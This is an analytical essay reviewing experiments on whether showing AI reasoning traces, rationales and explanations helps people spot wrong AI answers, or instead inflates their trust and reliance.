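No display helped people recognise which of their own answers were wrong. In each group, a correct answer had only a 56% to 59% chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, compared with 50% if ratings were random. Reporting 50% confidence on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any group's average (lower scores are better). People who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking while using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

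The scores do not translate directly into H and F, because they count participants' final answers, not how often people accepted or rejected the AI's. Someone could score 5.46 by copying almost everything, or by correcting several of the AI's mistakes and rejecting several of its correct answers. Participants' descriptions of how they used the AI offer some clues. In the full-trace group, 35% described the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten them.

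### Why the full-trace result is hard to interpret

The full-trace group also used a different model from the other groups. OpenAI provides no full traces for GPT-5, so Fernandes and colleagues gave this group gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, and gave the others GPT-5. They chose questions on which both models scored 5 out of 10, which largely rules out differences in how often the models were right. But one model's text may have been more persuasive or confusing than the other's, and gpt-oss-20b may have answered follow-up questions differently, for example by giving less help to a participant who asked it to clarify a step.

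Also, only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the AI's answer, and they could respond without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged the trace group to think for themselves, so traces may do more harm than they measured. That is possible, but people who did not press the button, or who had tired of reading by the time they reached it, would also have missed some of the AI's correct answers. A new experiment could resolve this by using one model for all groups and showing every answer the same way.

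The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw the answer without pressing anything. The summary group scored 0.07 questions lower on average, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.37 to 0.23, calculated from the reported averages and spreads. The summary is therefore unlikely to have improved scores by even a quarter of a question out of ten. Trust was nevertheless about 0.2 points higher with the summary on the five-point scale. The summary group also took longer, averaging 59 minutes against 43. Part of this time went on extra questions about the reasoning, which the answer-only group did not get and which might themselves have affected how people thought.

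The two experiments' results for summaries are compatible. Palod and colleagues' participants were 4.4 points more accurate with a summary than with the answer alone, but the groups were too small to distinguish this from no effect. But accuracy with the full trace was about seven points higher in one experiment and about seven points lower in the other.

### Experiments that found a benefit from explanations

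The largest benefit appeared in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which also used LSAT questions. Its 80 participants each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw a rationale got 72.5% right if GPT-5 wrote it and 55.5% if human experts did.

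People who saw the GPT-5 rationale were better at both accepting the AI's correct answers and correcting its wrong ones. When the AI was right, they chose its answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the answer-only group. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the correct one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. If the rationale had only made people more willing to agree with the AI, this second figure would have fallen. Of the 24-point improvement in accuracy, about 16 points came from accepting more correct answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

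This is the best evidence that displayed reasoning can improve judgement, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, which suggests a copying error in at least one result. The answer-only group scored surprisingly low, below the 60% they would have got by accepting every AI answer, so part of the benefit came from overcoming an unhelpful reluctance to follow the AI.

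Cohen and colleagues found no comparable benefit in visual puzzles, where participants worked out the missing panel in a pattern. Among 100 people in five groups, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a written rationale, a heat map or a list of probabilities to the AI's answer made no reliable difference. People who saw the rationale corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

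In a further experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation (either a written rationale or a heat map). Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence stayed about level, at 3.66 and then 3.61 out of five. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was then 48.8%.

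Doctors reading scans can compare an explanation with evidence in front of them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. Some received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. Others received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had been prompted to write. The radiologists who received the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

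The researchers say this is because doctors were better able to spot and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that. Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the standard output, the rate was 30.6% when the brief explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when it was correct.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every group. In those cases, the advantage was smaller (94.0% against 89.6%) and not statistically significant. However, that comparison leaves out many cases where AI advice could make the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness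 found an advantage for the reasoning. The benefit may be real, but better error detection does not convincingly explain it.

*LLM4Trust* (2026), a paper on using language models to evaluate trust, also reports a benefit in a very small study. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher. Neither figure is broken down by whether the model's output was correct.

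### Where the experiments disagree

Most of these experiments suggest that people accept more correct answers when they see reasoning or an explanation, but results differ when the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest evidence of harm. Its participants submitted the model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly only 17.2% of the time with an explanation, less often than without one. They were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation.

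In the same experiment, 28 participants said they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation, and one wrote that the lack of one made the answer "too hard to trust". This complicates every comparison with an answer-only group, because people may reject a bare answer for seeming incomplete, and any reasonable-looking text could remove that objection. If so, the improvement in accepting correct answers is real but depends on how suspicious people were to begin with.

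How well people can do without the display may explain some of the conflict. The answer-only group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment scored well above what copying the AI would have given them, so they had useful judgement that a display could disrupt. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants had little to go on except the text. This explanation fits the reversal between people who knew the answer and people who could not solve the problem, but not the visual puzzles, where people did poorly alone and still gained nothing from explanations.

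Another possibility is that a display helps when readers can check what it says. An LSAT rationale refers to sentences on the screen, so a reader can check whether a statement supports the conclusion. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. But Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their summaries did not help. A summary of how a model reached an answer may leave out the argument a reader needs to check, which a rationale is meant to give. No one has compared summaries and rationales on the same questions with the same participants.

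Only Palod and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues tested full traces from reasoning models. The strongest evidence of both benefit and harm comes from explanations written for people to read. The GPT-5 rationales in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues were the most successful display in any of these studies, but participants who saw them still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

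## Why does visible reasoning make people rely on an AI more?

People who see an AI's reasoning tend to agree with the AI more, even when they have important information that it lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people acting as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants first decided alone whether to hire, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback between candidates.

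Candidates had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. All three affected who was the right hire, and personality fit counted most. The AI never saw the personality score. Participants saw it only for the second 20 candidates, after the researchers had told them that the AI lacked it. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people for the first 20 candidates and less accurate for the next 20. One group saw only the recommendation, after the message "AI is thinking". The others also saw either one paragraph of reasoning (brief) or several (extensive).

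| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, phase one | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, phase two | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from phase one to phase two | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning made people trust the AI too much and crowded out their own knowledge.

### Did reasoning crowd out what people knew?

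"Crowded out" is a strong term for these results. In phase two, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often, which is less than one extra candidate out of the 20 they judged. Their accuracy still rose by 15 or 16 points once they had the personality score, more than four-fifths of the rise in the group without reasoning.

Compared with no reasoning, extensive reasoning also reduced disagreement with the AI by just under a fifth in both phases, from 11.3% of candidates to 9.3% in phase one and from 22.7% to 18.3% in phase two. It seems to push people towards the AI's answer in general. This does more harm in phase two, because people who disagree with the AI there more often have a good reason.

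Accuracy rose less partly because people started from a higher level. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in phase one, when following the AI was a good policy. If extensive reasoning had raised accuracy by 3.2 points in phase one and had no effect in phase two, it would have produced the same smaller rise without harming accuracy.

The agreement figures make that extreme case unlikely. Each decision was either "hire" or "don't hire", so if reasoning only moved people towards the AI's answer, two extra points of agreement could add at most two points of accuracy in phase one. That leaves a loss in phase two of at least 1.2 points with extensive reasoning, and the same calculation gives at least 0.7 points with brief reasoning. Both estimates assume that reasoning did not help people spot the AI's mistakes in phase one, and they ignore chance differences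 between the groups. Reasoning probably reduced accuracy in phase two, but perhaps by only about a point.

The text participants read was also quite different from a raw trace. Chen and colleagues took the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and prompted a model to rewrite it as three reasons for the decision, in the first person, as if it were still working out the answer. The brief version gave a single reason, and the prompt ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided argument made to look like thinking, similar to the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which also made people accept more answers.

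### What each possible cause predicts

There are several plausible reasons why such text would change people's decisions, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What should increase reliance | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| People accept an answer if it comes with any reason | The presence of a reason, whatever it says | An empty reason should work about as well as a good one |
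| Readers mistake easy reading for understanding | Smooth, simple text | The same argument should persuade less when it is harder to read |
| Visible work looks like good work | Signs of effort, such as a moving list of searches | Showing the work should raise ratings of identical results |
| The text sounds like a person thinking | First-person, step-by-step wording | The same argument should persuade less in impersonal wording |
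| Checking seems to cost more than it is worth | Answers that are hard to check | People should catch more mistakes when checking gets easier or mistakes cost more |

### Any reason at all

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

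In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software. They had 30 people use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

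| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it used the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT. The salad result is also hard to interpret because the supposedly empty explanation included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

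Other experiments have had conflicting results on how people respond to explanations that don't deserve their trust. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system whose answers they could hardly judge, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found the opposite when people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how it had reached its prediction. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, which they could easily form about a song, so a poor explanation may put people off when they already have an opinion.

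In the hiring experiment, a one-paragraph explanation increased agreement almost as much as a three-paragraph one. This fits the idea that people will accept any reason, but both explanations gave relevant reasons. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both empty ones and none, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. None of the experiments by Palod and colleagues, Fernandes and colleagues, or Chen and colleagues included an empty explanation.

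### Easy reading

People may also judge how well they understand something by how easy it is to read. A user could follow every sentence of a trace, feel that she understands the decision, and still be unable to tell whether a particular step is right.

Some evidence supports the first half of this idea, that explanations can make people feel they understand something when they don't. Most people who got empty explanations from the nutrition app felt that they understood how it worked. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. But neither experiment varied how easy the text was to read, so neither shows that readability was responsible.

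Buçinca and colleagues suspected the reverse, that an AI may seem more competent when its explanation is tiring to work through. To test which is right, researchers would need to keep the argument the same and change only the wording.

### Visible effort

Agents often show the searches they are running while the user waits. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) studied this technique with a simulated travel website. Everyone searched for the same trip and received the same flights at the same prices. While they waited, some people saw only a progress bar, and others also saw which sites were being searched and the fares as they came in. People who saw the search rated the service's value 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

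In another experiment, people tried two websites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. With a one-minute wait, 63% preferred the slow website if it showed its search, compared with 23% if it didn't. Questionnaires in later experiments suggested this was because people who saw the search thought the website had worked harder for them, felt more grateful, and valued it more.

Seeing the search affected people's ratings more than how many sites they thought it covered. Participants who read a list of about 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds without seeing the search estimated that the website had searched 53 sites. Those who watched the search estimated only 28, but gave a higher rating, 5.13 against 4.49. In a separate experiment, searching 36 sites instead of three made no reliable difference to the ratings.

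Showing the work made people rate a poor result lower. Buell and Norton built a mock dating website that presented a match with either an attractive or an unattractive photograph. After a 15-second wait, showing the search raised ratings from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photograph was attractive but lowered them from 3.23 to 2.47 when it was unattractive. Ratings fall this way only if people notice that the result is poor. The traveller in Lisbon would not notice at first, because her hotel looks excellent until she tries to cancel.

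Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, not whether they accepted its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment is closer to that question, and it rules out one simple version of the effort explanation, that people agreed with the AI more because they had waited for it to think. The group shown no reasoning waited as long as the group shown brief reasoning and also read that the AI was thinking, yet agreed with it less. People might still have seen the reasoning itself as effort. Longer reasoning didn't increase agreement, but this is weak evidence against the effort explanation because the number of sites searched didn't reliably affect ratings either.

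### Text that sounds like thinking

A reasoning trace may read like a colleague thinking aloud, and people may trust it as they would trust the colleague. Earlier research had linked human-like presentation to greater trust, so Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) always called the system "the AI" in the maze experiments they report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

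It is much less clear whether human-like wording explains the effect of reasoning. Both versions of the text in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment used the first person and were written as if someone were figuring out the answer, so there was no impersonal version for comparison. Real reasoning traces may also contain hesitation, which could make them sound human while also making readers more cautious.

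### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance largely as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain from it. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 5% chance that a mistake in her booking will cost her the €276 she paid. A check certain to reveal the mistake is then worth about €14 to her. She might spend two minutes reading the hotel's cancellation page, but probably not an hour reading the agent's full trace.

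To test this idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance, because people could easily solve them on their own. In the largest mazes (50 squares on each side), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than those who saw only the suggestion. They also accepted fewer in medium mazes, but that result was too uncertain to establish a difference.

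Other participants got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to match each word to the maze. This group accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation.

This counts against two of the other causes. If any explanation made people more accepting, the written directions should have increased overreliance compared with no explanation, but they didn't. If ease of reading were the problem, the highlighted route should have done the most harm, but it helped the most. The comparison has limits, because a list of directions makes no argument, and an error in a fluent paragraph is harder to spot than a route that crosses a wall. An easy-to-read explanation probably helps when it makes a mistake easier to see, but it could still do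 harm when it only makes the conclusion easier to accept.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the mistake as obvious as possible by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. Participants in the final study put a money value on the AI's help, and they valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

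The effort of checking explains why a display may reduce overreliance or leave it unchanged, but it doesn't readily explain why a display would increase agreement. People who decide that a trace isn't worth checking should rely on the AI about as much as people who never saw it, as happened with the written directions. Yet agreement rose in the hiring experiment, so the text must have had some other effect. It may have persuaded people by offering relevant arguments and leaving out the opposing ones. The mere presence of a reason, regardless of its content, may also have increased agreement, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

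### Explanations that verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. The large maze meets this condition because finding a route takes a long search, but checking one only requires following a line.

Their aim is for a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. Suppose the AI is right a proportion *a* of the time, and the person, working alone, is right a proportion *h* of the time on any problem. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, she can accept its correct answers and solve the remaining problems herself:

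Accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

A person who is right 60% of the time can reach 92% with an AI that is right 80% of the time, if she can tell when the AI is right. If she can't tell, she can follow it every time and score 80% or ignore it and score 60%. Even a poor AI can help when its answers are easy to check. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is 80% accurate reaches 82% with an AI that is only 10% accurate.

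To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations in earlier studies improved people's decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. In that situation, an explanation can help simply by making people follow the AI more often.

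The pattern in the 29 results is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. They say that written rationales did not allow it in one earlier study of logical reasoning, but GPT-5's rationales did help on the LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment. Those rationales may have been easier to verify. To test the argument properly, researchers would first have to measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, and then see whether it improves decisions. Otherwise, they could too easily call an explanation verifiable because it helped.

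### When does a trace make checking cheaper?

By this standard, a trace helps when it points the reader to something she can check with less effort than redoing the task. The booking agent's trace includes the question of whether the traveller can cancel the Saver rate, so she knows to open the cancellation terms, which takes a minute. If the agent writes only that it has compared several suitable hotels, she has nothing to look up. A useful passage in the middle of many pages may not help either, because finding it also takes effort.

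To check a claim that one option is the best, people need evidence about the alternatives too. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Highlighting the route to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away, so they predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, the hotel's own page can show the traveller that her room meets her conditions, but she needs the prices of the other suitable rooms to check that hers is the cheapest.

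A mistake in the reasoning doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, because a model can reach the right answer through a bad step. A reader who rejects the answer because of that step will then be wrong. If she ignores the reasoning without rejecting the answer, she still has to solve the problem herself and has saved no time.

Readers also need enough knowledge to check the reasoning. Someone who has forgotten how to integrate can follow the wording of a calculus solution without being able to check its steps. Some decisions can't be fully checked however much the reader knows. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether a person will commit another crime, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

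Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it lets the reader confirm that the answer is right. For example, a correct proof is good evidence for an answer even if the model guessed the answer first and wrote the proof afterwards.

The hiring experiment shows how a reader can check a claim and learn little from it. In one example, the AI advises against hiring a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief reasoning mentions a past candidate with the same experience and much better education who was not hired. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the ten past cases given to the AI also include someone with that better education and even less experience who was hired, and two people with identical scores, only one of whom was hired. Education and experience alone could not explain the past decisions.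 A participant who looked up the precedent would have found that the AI described it correctly, but would have learned little about whether to hire the candidate.

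## What happens to trust when the reasoning shows mistakes or hesitation?

Anthropic warned that people who read Claude's reasoning traces would find incorrect and half-baked passages. A reader who finds one has to decide whether it made the answer wrong or had no effect on it.

It helps to separate four cases. In each example, an agent is booking the traveller's two nights in Vienna for at most €150 a night, with free cancellation.

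| Case | Passage in the trace | What the agent does | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed step, wrong answer | "The free-cancellation filter was on, so the Saver rate is refundable." | Books the non-refundable Saver rate | Reject the booking |
| Flawed step, correct answer | "Two nights at €145 come to €280, within budget." | Books a refundable room at €145 (the total is €290, also within budget) | Accept the booking |
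| Reasoning contradicts the answer | "Only the Flexible rate allows cancellation." | Reports a Saver booking "with free cancellation" | Find out which is true |
| Doubt or self-correction | "Wait, the filter may cover the hotel and not the rate." | Either opens the rate's terms or books without looking | Check whether the agent settled the doubt |

If the traveller rejects a booking whenever she notices a problem in the trace, she avoids the Saver rate but also loses a good room because of an arithmetic error. Real traces can mix these cases. An agent might make a false statement, contradict it two lines later and still book the right room.

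### Flawed reasoning for a correct answer

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each. Every question came with a language model's yes-or-no answer and a few steps of reasoning. Half of the rationales were sound, and the researchers planted a factual or logical flaw in the rest. Some rationales ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a hesitant one, and some with neither. Each participant saw each of the six combinations once and accepted or rejected each answer.

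| | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer (out of 5) | Confidence in own decision (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Confident sentence | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Neither | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Hesitant sentence | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

People may have rejected correct answers because the rationales were flawed, so the lower acceptance doesn't necessarily show good judgement. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answered "no" with both rationales. The flawed one first placed Miami in California, then noted that it lies on the Atlantic and concluded that it was not on the West Coast. Sun and colleagues don't state that every answer was correct, but they describe planting flaws only in the rationales. If the other answers were also correct, the flaws led people to reject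 14% of correct answers instead of 6%.

None of the answers were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether noticing flaws would have protected people from mistakes. The high acceptance rate may also be weak evidence about the rationales, because many participants presumably knew where Miami is.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people use rationales to check the model's logic and adjust their trust. Participants' comments support this. One grew wary because the reasoning seemed to contradict an answer that looked right. They also claim that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would, but they didn't test this, because every participant received rationales.

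The researchers also varied whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, with no significant difference. But each group had only 22 or 23 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that, compared with showing the rationale alongside the answer, the delay could have lowered acceptance by up to 3 percentage points or raised it by up to 15, so timing could have mattered as much as the planted flaws did.

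### Verdicts that people already agree with

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 800 online workers each saw one case. Each case consisted of a photograph, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label that human annotators had given the situation, and half did not, so participants had reason to reject some of them.

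The reasoning was either sound or contained one of three planted errors:

- an omission, meaning that a step the verdict depended on was missing
- a contradiction, meaning that one statement conflicted with another
- a hallucination, meaning an invented detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

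| Reasoning | Reported an error (verdict matched the label) | Reported an error (verdict didn't match) | Agreement out of 7 (matched) | Agreement out of 7 (didn't match) | Trust out of 7 (matched) | Trust out of 7 (didn't match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
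| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.82 between agreement and trust, which is hard to interpret because each person gave the two ratings one after the other on similar scales. The table is better evidence, since the researchers chose which verdict and which reasoning each person saw.

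Both the verdict and the reasoning affected trust, but the verdict mattered more. A verdict that didn't match the label lowered trust by about 2.5 points when the reasoning was sound, while an invented detail lowered it by 1.4 points when the verdict matched. People therefore trusted a system with invented evidence and a verdict they liked (3.02) more than one with sound reasoning and a verdict they disliked (1.97).

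Basing trust on the answer rather than the reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks a moral verdict is plainly wrong has good reason not to want more verdicts from the same system, however tidy its reasoning. It is more worrying when the verdict is right but the reasoning would fail in the next case, because a satisfied reader has little reason to look for the problem. Basing trust on the answer also makes trust a poor guide when users can't judge the answer, as with most of the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

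Flaws in the reasoning also lower agreement with correct verdicts. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agreement with verdicts that matched the label fell from 5.86 to 4.68 when the reasoning contained an invented detail.

People reported more errors when they probably disagreed with the verdict, including in reasoning that had none. When the reasoning was sound, 27% reported an error if the verdict didn't match the label, compared with 4% if it did. The measure d' accounts for this tendency, and a higher value means people were better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. For contradictions, d' was about 1.9 when the verdict matched the label and 1.5 when it didn't. For omissions, it was about 1.3 when the verdict matched and 0.6 when it didn't. The size of these gaps is very uncertain, because each figure in the table comes from only about 100 people and the 4% is about four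 people. But there is no sign that disagreeing with a verdict made people better at judging the reasoning behind it.

Omissions were the hardest errors to find. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, 39% of people noticed them, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for hallucinations, even though the researchers had asked directly about errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. They also examined reasoning from six models without planting any errors, and found that omissions were the most common kind of error. A reader who sees no mistake in a trace may therefore have missed an omission, as could happen if the traveller's agent never mentioned cancellation.

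Participants who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. Park and colleagues note that this doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. People who noticed an error may have doubted the verdict because of it.

### When the reasoning contradicts the answer

A contradiction between the AI's reasoning and its answer should be the easiest warning to use, because the reader needs no outside knowledge to notice it. The best evidence on whether people use it comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

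| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d' (calculated from these rates) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The negative values of d' mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, whereas sources increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some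 of that gap may exist because more careful people open more links.

The contradictions arose by accident. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why wrong answers were right, three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

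People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even though it contained evidence against the answer. They accepted 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was none. The contradictions therefore seem to have offset the increase in accepted wrong answers that explanations caused, but the data don't show that a contradictory explanation was better than none.

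The comparison also has a weakness that the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the contradictory and consistent explanations belonged to different questions, and people may have found the three questions with contradictory explanations easier. The experiment also can't show how many correct answers people would reject because of a contradiction, since none of the explanations for correct answers contained one. Park and colleagues' results suggest that people would reject some, since contradictions lowered agreement with matching verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62.

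### Hesitant and confident wording

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the confidence or hesitation expressed in the rationale's last sentence influenced acceptance at least as much as the soundness of the reasoning. Acceptance differed by 12 points between confident and hesitant sentences, and by 8 points between sound and flawed rationales. The researchers assigned the sentences regardless of whether the rationale was sound, so the expressed confidence was unrelated to the rationale's quality. One participant nevertheless said that explicit statements of uncertainty had shown them how much they could trust the AI.

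Park and colleagues varied how confident the wording was throughout the reasoning. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "obviously". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with the wording.

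The paper interprets this to mean that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for reasoning with planted errors, so they evidently also include the sound reasoning. Confident wording may have reduced false alarms along with correct detections, in which case people would have become less willing to report errors but no worse at finding them. Settling this would require the false-alarm rate for each tone.

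Hesitation probably affected acceptance in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but not agreement in Park and colleagues', for two reasons. Sun and colleagues' hesitant sentence referred directly to the model's own reasoning and came at the end, where it was hard to miss. Their participants also saw all three kinds of ending and could compare them, while each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one tone.

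Showing people more detailed information about uncertainty doesn't reliably make them more careful. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain the model was about individual tokens agreed with the AI more often but didn't get better at detecting its errors. Those who saw its uncertainty about the relations in its answer clicked fewer links and searched the web less. The paper suggests that people may treat such information as a substitute for checking.

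Self-correction might affect readers differently from doubt, because they see the model trying to fix a problem. Several of Sun and colleagues' participants said they liked seeing an AI correct itself. However, the experiment did not vary self-correction, and people who like it might still accept a wrong correction. To test its effect, researchers could show the same final answer after reasoning with no mistakes, after a mistake that the model corrects, and after a mistake that it leaves uncorrected.

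### Does a model's hesitation predict its errors?

Losing trust in a model when it hesitates is reasonable only if models hesitate more before wrong answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers. Newer evidence suggests that hesitation carries some information about whether an answer is wrong, but this depends heavily on whether the hesitation appears in the answer or in the reasoning before it.

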